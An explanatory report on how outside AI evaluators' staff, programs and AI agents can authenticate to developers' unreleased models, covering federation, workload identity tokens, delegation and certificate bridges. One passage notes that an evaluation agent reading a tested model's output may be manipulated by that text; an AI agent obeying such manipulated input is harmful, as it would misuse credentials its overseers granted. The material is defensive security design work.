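The most common way to set up accounts is just-in-time provisioning, in which the developer's server creates Tomasz's account when he first arrives with a valid assertion. This needs little coordination, but the developer learns of him only when he signs in and may never learn that he has left. Old accounts accumulate, and attackers can target them.

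NIST suggests closing inactive accounts, and gives 120 days of inactivity as a possible limit for a service people use weekly. That is far too long for a three-week evaluation. The developer knows when the engagement ends and can set every account to expire that day.

With pre-provisioning, Larkfield's system sends the developer a list of accounts before anyone signs in, and later sends any changes to that list. A common standard for this is SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). When Larkfield closes Tomasz's account, its system has to notify the developer's system, which then has to unlink him from his account there. The disadvantages are that the two systems' lists can stop matching, and that the developer receives details of people who may never use the service.

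Ephemeral provisioning links Tomasz to an account only until his session ends, and the developer keeps no long-term record of him. This protects privacy but suits evaluations poorly, because a developer may need to find out months later who ran a particular experiment.

For six people, pre-provisioning looks like the best of these options, even if someone at Larkfield updates the list by hand. When a person leaves, the developer can disable their account instead of deleting it, which blocks access but keeps the records for an investigation.

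### When an employee resigns mid-engagement

Tomasz signs in at 9:00 on Monday, and his assertion expires at 9:05. The developer's portal keeps sessions open for 12 hours. At 11:00 he resigns after a quarrel, and at 11:05 Larkfield closes his account.

From then on Tomasz can't obtain a new assertion, but the browser tab he opened at 9:00 still works. An assertion's expiry time limits only how long the developer may use it to start a session, and closing a session at the identity provider does not necessarily close the sessions that came from it. Tomasz could keep querying the model until 21:00, nearly ten hours after Larkfield thought it had shut him out.

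How soon his access really ends depends on what the developer has set up.

| Arrangement | When Tomasz loses access |
|---|---|
| 12-hour session, no notice from Larkfield | 21:00 |
| Larkfield emails within two hours and the developer acts at once | 13:05 at the latest |
| One-hour sessions, each needing a new assertion | About 12:05 at the latest |
| Larkfield's system sends an automatic signal that ends sessions | About 11:05 |

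OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to tell OpenAI within two hours when someone with access that OpenAI manages leaves or changes role. Such a rule helps, but it depends on a person remembering to send a message.

Automatic signals, which NIST calls shared signaling, go directly from one organisation's system to the other's. NIST recommends sending one when an organisation closes or suspends an account, or suspects that someone has broken into it. The trust agreement has to state what the recipient will do. If it mentions only closing the account, the developer's software might do that but leave the tab working. Larkfield and the developer should specify in the agreement that the signal ends every session and cancels every access token, the short-lived credential that Tomasz's scripts need to use the model.

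NIST permits a service to offer direct sign-in alongside federated sign-in. If Tomasz once set a password with the developer, closing his Larkfield account does not disable it. The simplest remedy is for the developer not to offer evaluators direct sign-in.

He might also join another evaluator that works with the same developer. NIST allows a service to link several outside identities to one local account. If the developer linked his that way, he could still sign in through his new employer after his Larkfield identity was removed, and the account might still contain Larkfield's confidential transcripts. The developer can avoid this by giving him a separate account for each employer.

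None of this recovers files he has already downloaded, but his five colleagues can keep working without interruption, which they could not have done with a shared key.

### Federations with many members

Larkfield can negotiate a trust agreement directly with one developer. If 30 evaluators each wanted to work with 6 developers, they would need 180 such agreements and 180 exchanges of keys.

In a multilateral federation, each organisation accepts one set of common rules instead of making a separate agreement with every other organisation, so 36 organisations need only 36 memberships. A federation authority vets applicants and periodically checks that members still comply with the rules. It can also publish the list of members and their keys. Under NIST's guidelines, a member may accept every identity provider the authority has approved or only some of them.

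Universities have worked this way for years. A university joins its national federation, and eduGAIN connects the national federations. A physicist from Kraków can use her university account to sign in to a service in Melbourne, even if the two institutions have never negotiated. NIST calls this interfederation, in which a new authority accepts identity providers that one authority has vetted and services that another has vetted.

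AI evaluators could copy this, with a government institute or an industry body as the authority. Nobody appears to have done so yet. The case for it is weaker today than the arithmetic suggests, because OpenAI began its embedded assessments with only four outside organisations, and four agreements are manageable. An authority also costs money, and if it admits a careless evaluator, it exposes every developer that trusts its list. For now, bilateral agreements based on a common template might achieve most of the saving.

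Some developers would also worry about confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. A membership list doesn't have to reveal who is working with whom. However, some federations route sign-ins through a proxy, a server that accepts assertions from identity providers and issues its own to the services, and whoever runs the proxy can see who signs in where. An attacker who breaks into it could also get into the services without attacking anyone else. On the other hand, the proxy can hide the members' user lists from one another and translate between SAML and OpenID Connect.

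Larkfield has a smaller version of this problem internally, because its identity provider records which of its staff sign in to which developer's systems. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organisation gives each unreleased model an animal codename and tells only the researchers directly involved which developer it comes from. An evaluator with rules like these would also have to restrict access to its sign-in logs.

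### When the identity provider is weak

All seven checks depend on Larkfield's identity provider being trustworthy. An attacker who steals its signing key, or takes over an administrator's account, can issue an assertion for Tomasz or for an employee who never existed, with the right issuer, audience and nonce and a genuine signature. NIST's *Guidance for Identity Providers* warns that such a compromise affects every service that relies on the provider, so one break-in at Larkfield could give an attacker access to unreleased models at several competing developers.

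In May 2026, the evaluator METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. They tried leaked passwords on its sign-in services, and they tried to obtain OAuth tokens and trick staff into giving up their credentials. METR found no sign that the hackers reached any non-public data.

METR was fairly well prepared for the attack. Its identity provider accepts only FIDO2, a standard for signing in with a hardware key or a chip in the user's device, so an attacker can't sign in with a leaked password. Each FIDO2 key works only with the website where the user registered it, so a lookalike site can't capture a login that works on the real one. For most services, staff also have to use a device that METR has approved. After the attack, METR hired a security lead. A five-person evaluator may not have one, and its identity provider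 may accept a password and a code sent by text message.

The strongest technical remedy is the extra key at FAL3. In one version, which NIST calls a bound authenticator, the developer records a public key for Tomasz's hardware key in his local account. When he signs in, he presents Larkfield's assertion and then proves directly to the developer that he holds the hardware key, so neither a forged assertion nor a stolen hardware key is enough on its own. In the other version, the assertion identifies a key that the developer can verify independently, usually through a certificate that both organisations trust.

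The developer has to be careful about how it first links a hardware key to Tomasz. NIST allows him to register his own key after a federated sign-in. But if an attacker has taken over Larkfield's identity provider and signs in before Tomasz does, the developer will register the attacker's key under Tomasz's name. It is safer for the developer to hand him a key in person after checking his identity, or to send one to an address it has verified, and doing this for six people takes an afternoon.

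Even with FAL3, malware on Tomasz's laptop could misuse the session after he signs in, and no sign-in method can stop Tomasz himself from misusing his access.

A small evaluator can spend less by renting an identity provider from a specialist security company and setting it to accept only hardware keys. The trust agreement can require this, and the developer can ask for an independent assessment. If an evaluator has only two staff and a shared inbox, guest accounts with hardware keys are probably safer than federation, as long as the developer sets an end date for each account.

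Signals can also limit the damage after a break-in. If the developer notices Tomasz's account behaving oddly and tells Larkfield, NIST requires Larkfield to investigate. If Larkfield confirms the suspicion, it has to alert every other service where someone used the account during that time, which can include the developer's competitors.

### What developers have published

Developers appear to have published nothing about how outside evaluators sign in. Their contracts may well cover it.

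The clearest public evidence comes from the evaluator METR, which says its most carefully guarded credentials include API keys for unreleased models, for hidden chains of thought and for models without the usual safeguards. So at least some access to unreleased models still relied on keys in 2026. METR doesn't disclose whether each researcher has a separate key. Its internal proxy checks authorisation on every request, and a proxy like that could hold a developer's key so that no researcher needs a copy. METR would then know who sent each prompt, but the developer would know only that it came from METR.

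OpenAI's rules for subcontractors come closer to what federation needs. A subcontractor must name everyone who will work on a project 15 days in advance and report changes within 24 hours. It must use single sign-on (one account for many services) where feasible, require a second proof of identity besides a password, and be able to trace privileged actions to a named person or an approved service account. It must also verify its staff's identities to NIST's strictest level, or an equivalent that OpenAI approves.

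These rules do not mention evaluators, and one would suit evaluators badly because it bars staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. The rules also do not specify whether OpenAI's own systems accept assertions from a subcontractor's identity provider. Still, they show that at least one developer already expects outside firms to manage identities at roughly the standard that federation requires.

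*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place. For staff sign-in, short deadlines may partly explain the gap. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get access to a model more than a few weeks before its launch, and emailing a key is much quicker than negotiating a trust agreement. But the agreement doesn't depend on any particular model, so a developer and an evaluator who expect to work together again can set it up between releases.

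## How can an evaluator's programs and AI agents authenticate without a stored key?

Tomasz can touch a hardware key when he signs in, but Larkfield's test program runs on a rented cloud computer between midnight and six, when nobody is there to touch one. It sends thousands of questions to three checkpoints. The simplest way to give the program access is to put an API key in its configuration file, but people then copy the file to a second machine, back it up, or paste it into a message when something breaks.

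Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored key. The cloud platform that started the program can confirm the program's identity, much as Larkfield's identity provider confirms Tomasz's. The developer accepts the platform's signed statement of that identity and gives the program an access token that soon expires.

### From a signed identity to an access token

In Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, an administrator must first set up three things to tell the developer's systems which statements to accept. An issuer entry records which platform to trust and where to find its public keys. A service account is a named account for a program, with no email address or password. A rule allows a program with a particular name on that platform to act as that service account.

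At 2:00 the test program starts.

1. It asks the platform for proof of its identity. The platform returns an assertion as a JWT (JSON Web Token), a common format for signed statements. The JWT names the program and expires at, say, 2:10.
2. The program sends the assertion to the developer's token service and states which service account it wants to use.
3. The token service checks the assertion much as it would check Tomasz's, and compares the program's name with the rule.
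4. If everything matches, the token service returns an access token.
5. The program attaches this token to each question it sends to the model. Shortly before the token expires, the program gets a new assertion and exchanges it for another token.

The configuration file now contains only identifiers, which can't get a thief in.

Anthropic's step 2 follows RFC 7523, an internet standard that lets a program present a JWT to get an access token. OpenAI follows RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which defines a more general swap of one token for another. The request can also name a party that will act on the subject's behalf. For a test program working on its own, the two standards have much the same effect.

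The rule must be specific about which programs it accepts. GitHub, where many teams run automated tests, can sign an assertion for each job, as OpenAI's *GitHub Actions* describes. But GitHub uses the same issuer name for all its customers, so a rule that checked only the issuer and recipient could let in a stranger's program. Anthropic's *WIF reference* (workload identity federation) rules out such a configuration. A rule that accepts every program at Larkfield is still too broad, because it would let in an intern's experiment. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends exact matches and a separate account for each program.

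Federation can also replace one stored key with another. *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from the identity software company WSO2, describes an AI agent that signs in to its own organisation's identity server with an ID and a secret, then exchanges the resulting JWT for a Claude token. The agent has no Anthropic key, but anyone who copies its secret can get Claude tokens the same way. A program on a cloud platform needs no such secret because the platform can identify it by where it runs.

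### What OpenAI and Anthropic support

Both companies document workload identity federation for ordinary API customers. Anthropic made it generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

| | OpenAI API | Claude API |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | RFC 8693 | RFC 7523 |
| Platforms that can vouch for a program | Those in OpenAI's set-up guides, including the big clouds and GitHub | Any that follows OpenID Connect |
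| Life of an access token | At most one hour | One minute to 24 hours; one hour by default |
| Access token from an assertion with five minutes left | Lasts at most five minutes | Lasts at most ten minutes |
| Limits on the token | Optional permissions, within those of the service account | Model queries only, or wider access |

Neither company's documentation on federation mentions outside evaluators or unreleased models. If a developer made a checkpoint available to Larkfield's customer account, the same tokens would presumably work for it. But Larkfield's administrator would then write the rules and might be able to create an ordinary API key. A developer that wants no stored keys would have to disable them for that account or forbid them in the contract.

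Both companies still offer API keys. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends them for prototyping and scripts, and federation for production work on cloud platforms. A hastily built evaluation may look more like a script than production work, even if the model it tests is the developer's most sensitive asset.

Old keys can also stay in use by accident. Anthropic's software library checks for an API key before federation settings. If Tomasz sets up federation but leaves an old key in the program's environment, the program keeps using the key and everything appears to work. He has to check which credential the program is using, remove the key everywhere it is stored and then delete it from the account.

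Federation also does little to limit what a program may do once it is authenticated. Anthropic does not offer permissions for individual resources, so restricting Larkfield's program to one checkpoint and 5,000 queries would require other controls.

### Identities on the evaluator's own machines

Larkfield may run some tests on its own computers, where no cloud provider can confirm a program's identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for issuing identities to programs on any kind of machine.

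Larkfield would set up an identity domain for programs, which SPIFFE calls a trust domain. Each program gets an ID made up of the domain's name and its own, such as larkfield/overnight-tests. To prove that ID, the program requests a short-lived certificate or JWT from a service on the same machine. The program doesn't need a password because the service can learn from the operating system which program sent the request.

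To verify these, the developer needs Larkfield's public keys, which SPIFFE packages as a trust bundle. Larkfield publishes its bundle at a fixed address, and the developer's system fetches a copy and checks regularly for changes. The recommended default is a check every five minutes. At that rate, Larkfield should publish a new key 15 to 25 minutes before using it, so that the developer's system gets the key in time even if it misses one or two checks.

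SPIFFE requires the developer to enter Larkfield's domain name rather than have software infer it from the bundle's address. If Larkfield kept its bundle on a web-hosting company's site and the developer's software took the domain name from that address, the software would treat Larkfield's keys as the hosting company's. Larkfield could then impersonate the hosting company's programs. The developer and Larkfield also need a safe way to exchange these settings, and ordinary email is a poor one because an attacker can forge it.

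Federation between two SPIFFE domains is one-way unless each has the other's bundle. If only the developer has the other side's bundle, it can authenticate Larkfield's programs, but Larkfield can't authenticate the developer's programs through SPIFFE. A developer that doesn't run SPIFFE can still fetch Larkfield's bundle and use it to check incoming requests.

The developer must keep each evaluator's bundle separate. If it pooled Larkfield's keys with a second evaluator's and accepted any identity signed by a key in the pool, the second evaluator could create an identity in the name of Larkfield's test program and perhaps read Larkfield's unpublished results.

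When the engagement ends, the developer deletes Larkfield's bundle from all its servers and stops fetching updates. Larkfield's programs can no longer authenticate, although any access tokens they already have may keep working until they expire.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers exchange a SPIFFE JWT for an access token. OpenAI doesn't accept SPIFFE certificates, and it requires the JWT to include its issuer and time of issue, which are optional in SPIFFE. Larkfield would have to make sure its system adds both to its JWTs.

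### How long a stolen credential works

If the developer cancels all credentials at the end of a six-week engagement, a thief who copies an API key on the first day can use it for up to six weeks, while a copied 15-minute token works for at most 15 minutes.

| Credential | Longest use after one theft | Minimum number needed for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| API key | 60,480 minutes | 1 |
| 24-hour token | 1,440 minutes | 42 |
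| One-hour token | 60 minutes | 1,008 |
| 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 4,032 |

The program renews its own tokens, so 4,032 renewals require no human work unless the token service fails. Anthropic's library first tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires and can keep using the old one until 30 seconds before expiry, so a brief outage shouldn't interrupt the test.

A thief making ten requests a second could send 9,000 prompts to a helpful-only model in 15 minutes, so the developer should also limit the number of queries.

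The table applies to a thief who has copied the credential but can't get another. An intruder who controls the running program can keep requesting new tokens, because the platform still authenticates the program. In the theft from METR, short-lived tokens wouldn't have kept the attacker out while the researcher's app was open. But once METR closed it, any tokens the attacker had copied would soon have expired.

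A thief could also steal the platform's assertion and exchange it before the program does. If an assertion has a serial number, Anthropic by default accepts it only once. If the thief used it first, the program's attempt would fail, and Anthropic's authentication history would show that somebody had already used it. Larkfield would still have to investigate, because a program that retries a request by mistake causes the same error.

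### Tying a token to a key

A server accepts an ordinary access token, called a bearer token, from anyone who presents it. Mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the program presents one too, and signs part of the connection set-up to prove that it has the matching private key. Under RFC 8705, the developer's token service can put a fingerprint of the program's certificate in the access token. When the program sends a question, the model's server checks this fingerprint against the certificate used for the connection. Someone who steals only the token can't use it, because they don't have the private key needed to make a matching connection.

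DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), defined in RFC 9449, adds proof of key possession to each request instead. The program creates a key pair and, when it asks for a token, proves that it holds the private key. The token service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every question, the program sends a small signed proof containing the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The server verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token. A thief can't reuse a captured proof at another address, and the server can reject proofs that are old or repeated. The proof doesn't cover the text of the question, so the encrypted connection has to protect the text.

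Mutual TLS can be hard to use if a proxy between the two organisations ends one encrypted connection and starts another, because the model's server then doesn't receive the program's certificate directly. DPoP avoids this problem but requires a new signature for each request.

OpenAI offers a partial version of this protection. In OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, a program can get its token with a certificate instead of a JWT, and must then present an accepted certificate with every request, so a thief with only the token can't use it. But OpenAI verifies the token and certificate separately and doesn't tie them together, so another program at Larkfield with its own accepted certificate could apparently use the stolen token. The developer's log would then probably show the wrong program.

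OpenAI also doesn't check certificate revocation lists during the exchange, so Larkfield can't rely on revocation to block a lost certificate. Anthropic's federation documentation describes only bearer tokens.

If the private key is in a file next to the token, a thief will probably copy both. The key is safer in a chip or a separate service that signs requests without releasing it, though an intruder who controls the program can still get requests signed. Short-lived bearer tokens are probably enough for benchmarks on a model with its safeguards on. For helpful-only models, evaluators and developers should consider key-bound tokens.

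### AI agents that act for a person

At 18:00 Tomasz asks an AI agent to read the day's transcripts, find suspicious answers and test them further overnight. If the agent uses his session, the developer's log will record its 2,000 questions as his. If it uses only its own account, the log won't show who gave it the task.

Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies it as Tomasz, and the model's server can't tell the agent from Tomasz. With delegation, the token identifies Tomasz as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the developer can see both. To request a delegated token, the agent normally presents one assertion about Tomasz and one about itself. The assertion about Tomasz can specify which agent may act for him, so the token service can refuse a different agent.

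If the agent gives part of the work to a second agent, a new token can name the second agent as the current actor and record the first as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, the server must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request.

The agent should also have fewer permissions than Tomasz. He may be allowed to query three checkpoints and download logs, while the agent needs only to query one. RFC 8693 suggests limiting a delegated token's permissions and lifetime but lets the developer set the limits. The way agents delegate to one another can keep a security failure from spreading or make it worse, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

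Agents are riskier than ordinary test programs because the text they read can change what they do. Fowler (2026) argues in *OpenAI's Fotis Chantzis on why identity protocols weren't designed for agents* that sign-in methods assume a person's intentions stay fairly stable after login. Fowler was writing for 1Password, which sells credential software, but the point applies well to evaluations. Tomasz's agent spends the night reading the output of a model that might try to manipulate it, so the developer should check the agent's permissions on every request and perhaps ask Tomasz to approve unusual ones.

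Keeping credentials where the agent can't read them also helps. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents separates the software that manages an agent from the environment where model-written code runs, and keeps credentials out of that environment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). A manipulated agent then can't reveal the credentials, but it may still be able to send harmful requests through the software that holds them.

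Existing products often identify the agent or the person but not both. Anthropic's *Token reference* describes how Claude, working in a company's Slack channels, authenticates to the company's other systems. Each channel has its own agent with its own identity. The agent's token lasts about ten minutes, nobody can revoke it early, and it contains nothing about the person who made the request. OpenAI's documented token exchange has no field for a second identity, so the resulting token can identify a service account but can't show that the agent is acting for Tomasz.

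Some security companies sell products that record both. Keycard says its system links every action to the user who started the task and narrows access at each handover, as reported in Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*.

Delegation also matters when an employee leaves. If Tomasz resigns and his agent has its own workload identity, the agent can keep getting tokens after Larkfield closes his account, because the platform verifies the program's identity without checking whether he still works there. Requiring a fresh assertion about Tomasz at each renewal would stop the agent, but it would also interrupt overnight work unless his identity provider could issue assertions while he was away. RFC 8693 allows a longer-lived refresh token for such cases, but the agent could then keep working after he left. For a small evaluator, the safest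 approach is probably to link each agent to the person who started it and stop the agent's running jobs when that person's account closes.

### Standards for agents across organisations

In 2026, individual contributors had several relevant drafts before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFC standards. These drafts don't represent an IETF consensus, and they expire after about six months unless somebody renews or replaces them.

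According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), RFC 8693 already lets a token name an actor, but other OAuth standards have no consistent way to do so. McGuinness proposes a common format for people's agents that work across organisations. The April version of the draft was set to expire on 1 November.

A chain of agents is harder to verify. If three agents exchange tokens in turn, the last token may list all of them, but the developer has no standard way to check that nobody removed or invented a step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules for checking the chain. Some reveal the whole chain and others only part of it, which could matter to an evaluator that doesn't want a developer to see how it organises its work.

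*WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026) proposes a way for a server to find an organisation's public keys when that organisation's programs are new to it, but leaves open whether to trust the organisation. An evaluator and a developer don't need this method if they have a contract, because they can exchange keys when they sign the contract.

Without waiting for these standards, Larkfield can ask the developer for a separate service account for each agent, give each account only the permissions its task needs, and record which employee started each run. The developer would still have to ask Larkfield who was behind a suspicious request, but Larkfield could look up the answer instead of asking six people.

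## When do certificates and a bridge between certificate authorities help?

Larkfield's identity provider has to be running when Tomasz signs in through federation. A certificate, which binds his public key to his name, removes this requirement. Larkfield's certificate authority (CA) signs it once, and he can present it until it expires. But the developer doesn't run Larkfield's CA or control whom it certifies, so the developer needs a reason to let its servers trust that CA.

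### Checking a certificate from another organisation's CA

A server starts from a trust anchor, which is a name and public key that an administrator has installed and that the server accepts without further proof. The anchor usually belongs to a root CA, the top authority in an organisation. The server then needs a chain of certificates from the anchor to Tomasz, each containing the key that verifies the next.

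The checking procedure comes from Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, a standard usually known as RFC 5280. For each certificate in the chain, the server checks that:

- the signature verifies with the key from the previous certificate, or with the trust anchor's key if this is the first one
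- the issuer's name matches the holder of the previous certificate
- the current date falls within the certificate's validity period
- the issuer has not revoked it
- the holder is a CA with permission to sign certificates, unless this is the last certificate.

Without the check on CA status, Tomasz could use his own key to certify a friend. If every check succeeds, he still has to sign the server's random number, because anyone can copy a certificate.

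To revoke a certificate, a CA usually adds its serial number to a signed list that servers download. Suppose Tomasz loses the smart card that holds his private key, and Larkfield's CA revokes his certificate at 10:15. A server that downloaded the list at 9:00 and won't fetch another until 9:00 the next day will keep accepting the certificate for nearly 23 hours. The server can instead check each certificate's status with the CA as it arrives, but then it needs a working connection to the CA's status service.

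Larkfield will soon be unable to use its website's certificate to identify its programs. According to IdenTrust's *Important Announcements*, web certificates that this commercial CA issues from 15 February 2027 will identify only servers, ahead of a March deadline in the rules for Google's Chrome browser. An evaluator that wants mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, will have to get its programs' certificates from another source, such as a private CA.

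### Three ways to join two domains

The developer could install Larkfield's root as an extra trust anchor. Shimaoka (2008), in *Memorandum for Multi-Domain Public Key Infrastructure Interoperability*, treats such trust lists separately from arrangements in which CAs certify one another. Installing a root takes minutes, but the server may then accept a certificate that Larkfield's CA issues in the name of the developer's own chief executive. Only some software lets an administrator restrict an imported root. To end the arrangement, an administrator has to delete the root from every server.

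With direct cross-certification, the developer's root CA signs a certificate for Larkfield's CA. The developer's servers need no new trust anchor because the chain starts from the developer's own root. The cross-certificate can limit what Larkfield may vouch for, and the developer can end the arrangement by revoking the certificate, as long as its servers check for revocation. If Larkfield wants to verify the developer's servers in the same way, its CA signs a certificate for the developer's root CA.

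A bridge CA exchanges cross-certificates with many organisations, so any member can build a certificate chain to any other. Each member keeps its own root as its trust anchor, and the bridge issues no certificates to the members' staff.

Here is Tomasz's chain through a bridge:

| Certificate | Holder | Signer | Where the server gets the key to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge CA | The developer's root CA | The trust anchor on the server |
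| 2 | Larkfield's CA | The bridge CA | Certificate 1 |
| 3 | Tomasz | Larkfield's CA | Certificate 2 |

The developer's root never certified Larkfield, and the bridge has no record of Tomasz. His laptop could check the developer's server through the bridge only if Larkfield's CA certified the bridge and the bridge certified the developer's CA.

### Matching identity checks and limiting names

The chain shows that Larkfield's CA certified Tomasz, but not how carefully it checked him. A certificate can therefore include a number that identifies its certificate policy, the rules under which the CA issued it.

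Say Larkfield has two policies. Under "staff", someone checks a passport in person and the private key stays on a smart card. Under "guest", a working email address is enough. The developer has its own scale and requires level 3 for helpful-only models. Level 3 is roughly equivalent to Larkfield's "staff", but a server can't match the two by name.

Policy mapping solves this by declaring in a cross-certificate that two policies are equivalent. Certificate 1 equates the developer's level 3 with a bridge policy called "hardware", and certificate 2 equates "hardware" with Larkfield's "staff". The server can then treat Tomasz's certificate as level 3. If the server's administrator has set it to require level 3, it rejects a guest's certificate, because Larkfield's "guest" policy has no mapping to level 3.

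People have to make the mapping by reading both sets of rules and deciding whether they are close enough. If the bridge's staff get this wrong for one evaluator, every developer that relies on the mapping inherits the mistake.

Name constraints limit which names a CA may vouch for. Certificate 2 could limit Larkfield's CA to email addresses at Larkfield. If an intruder used that CA to certify someone at another evaluator, the server would reject the chain. The developer can also exclude its own names in certificate 1, so that no outside CA can vouch for its employees.

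A name constraint applies only to the type of name it specifies. A limit on email addresses has no effect on a certificate that contains only a server name, so the cross-certificate has to constrain every type of name the developer's software accepts.

The developer can also limit how many CAs may follow the bridge in a chain. A limit of one allows Tomasz's chain but rejects any chain that continues through a second bridge. It also rejects evaluators that use a root CA and a separate CA for issuing staff certificates, which is a common arrangement.

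### Six developers and twelve evaluators

Suppose 6 developers want to verify people from 12 evaluators. If every evaluator works with every developer, direct cross-certification takes 6 × 12 = 72 links. With a bridge, each organisation needs one link, so the total is 6 + 12 = 18. If developers and evaluators want to verify each other, each link takes two certificates, for a total of 144 certificates without a bridge and 36 with one.

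In practice, an evaluator may work with only one or two developers, which shrinks the advantage.

| Situation | Direct links | Links with a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator works with all 6 developers | 72 | 18 |
| Each evaluator works with 2 developers | 24 | 18 |
| Each evaluator works with 1 developer | 12 | 18 |
| A new evaluator joins and works with all 6 | 6 more | 1 more |

A bridge needs fewer links than direct connections only if evaluators work with more than 1.5 developers on average. Connecting OpenAI to its four embedded evaluators would take four links directly, or five with a bridge.

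A bridge saves work only on verifying identity. Each of the 72 pairs of evaluator and developer would still need a contract and a decision about what the evaluator may do. A bridge also concentrates risk, because a thief who stole its private key could certify a fake thirteenth evaluator to all six developers.

### The US Federal Bridge

The main real-world example is the US Federal Bridge Certification Authority, part of the Federal Public Key Infrastructure (FPKI), a network of government and commercial CAs. *Federal Public Key Infrastructure 101*, a guide from the US General Services Administration, describes the bridge as the link between the federal government's root CA and other CAs whose policies are comparable but different. An agency can use the bridge to verify a contractor's smart card, for example.

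The FPKI Policy Authority's *FBCA Cross-Certification Evaluation Framework* (2024) sets the rules for joining the bridge. A private organisation needs a business case that shows a benefit to the US government, and a letter supporting that case signed by a sponsor in a federal agency. It must also prove that it can bear the financial risks of running its CA.

An independent auditor then has to confirm that the CA operates according to its written policy. The applicant compares this policy with the bridge's, and the authority's staff review the comparison. The bridge's levels include Rudimentary, Basic, Medium, Medium Hardware, and High, which is only for governments. The authority votes on the application after technical tests. An applicant that fails the tests three times, or spends more than a year on them, may have to apply again. Meeting every requirement doesn't guarantee approval.

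Another bridge can also join if it has at least two members that run independent CAs and are separate tax entities from the bridge. The joining bridge must keep on file a current audit letter for each member. If its operator also wants to run a CA that issues certificates to people, it has to show how it will handle the conflict of interest.

Every member needs an independent audit at least once a year, with no gap between the periods covered. *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information* lists three connected bridges in its review schedule: CertiPath and the Transglobal Secure Collaboration Program, which both grew out of the aerospace and defence industry, and the Southwest Texas Regional Advisory Council (STRAC), which coordinates emergency care.

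In 2026 the government set out to replace the bridge's 2048-bit RSA key with a 4096-bit one. Under the plan in *Federal Bridge CA G5 Migration*, the bridge would switch keys on 27 August and sign new certificates for 11 connected CAs by 4 September. Those CAs belong to the three bridges, two government agencies and six companies. The old and new certificate chains would both work for a time, and the government would revoke the old bridge certificate by 30 November.

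IdenTrust, one of the six companies, reports that it has its new certificate and that the old bridge certificate will be retired on 1 December. Organisations that rely on the bridge had to install the new certificates before then or risk losing contact with their partners. Similarly, if the bridge in the invented case changed its key, each of the six developers would have to issue it a new certificate, and the bridge would have to sign new ones for all twelve evaluators.

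### Finding the right chain

A server has to find a chain of certificates before it can check it. Tomasz's laptop, for example, might send only his certificate, so the server would have to find the other two. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues, 2005) gives software developers separate guidance on finding chains.

*FPKI Ecosystem Changes* describes how certificates in the federal network include an address where software can find the certificate of the CA that signed them. Most CA certificates also include an address where software can find the certificates that the CA has issued to others. Software can therefore search upwards from a person's certificate or downwards from a root certificate.

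Cross-certificates can create several routes between the same two points, and even loops, in which a root certifies a bridge that certifies the root. A server may then choose a chain that leads to the wrong root.

STIG Viewer's *Windows Server 2025 must have the DOD Interoperability Root Certificate Authority (CA)* (2026) reproduces a US Defense Department rule meant to prevent this. The rule requires administrators of unclassified systems to put certain genuine cross-certificates in Windows' store of untrusted certificates. Otherwise, a computer may build a chain to a root outside the department, and the user can't sign in to the department's websites. The federal migration plan also advises agencies to block the certificates that lead from the bridge back to the government's root.

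Larkfield's staff would find this kind of failure hard to diagnose, because their certificates would be valid and might work at five developers but not at the sixth. Sending the whole certificate chain with each sign-in would help, though the server could still use a different one.

### Revoking access in practice

The old Federal Bridge certificate doesn't expire until December 2029. Once the government revokes it, systems that check for revocation will stop using it, but other systems could accept it for three more years. The migration plan therefore also recommends adding it to each system's untrusted store by hand.

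Revocation also requires an authority willing to cut off a member. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, kept a record of failures at Symantec, then a large commercial CA. That record, *CA/Symantec Issues*, describes how Symantec was slow to cut off UniCredit, which ran a CA under Symantec's authority without the required audits. In 2016, UniCredit repeatedly issued certificates that broke industry rules. Symantec received an assessment in July that didn't meet the audit standard, but gave UniCredit until the end of November to move to another system, to avoid disrupting UniCredit's business. Symantec revoked UniCredit's authority only after UniCredit issued another certificate in October, when it was supposed to have stopped.

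A bridge for AI evaluators would face similar pressure. Cutting off a careless evaluator could halt its tests at six developers, perhaps a week before a release. The rules should therefore state in advance which failures lead to immediate revocation and who decides.

### Trust that nobody intended

Symantec was also involved in the best-documented case of unintended trust. Firefox trusted Symantec's CAs, and from 2009 Symantec regularly had a valid cross-certificate for the Federal Bridge. As far as Mozilla could tell, Firefox therefore accepted certificates from the entire federal network, including some unaudited CAs. The government had applied to join Mozilla's list of trusted roots but seemed unlikely to succeed.

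In that application to Mozilla, the government had described the bridge as becoming "a world-wide transitive-trust engine". Symantec apparently didn't realise until early 2016 that its certificate extended this trust to browsers. It let the certificate expire in July 2016. IdenTrust, which had created similar links from 2011, revoked its certificate about a week after Mozilla notified it.

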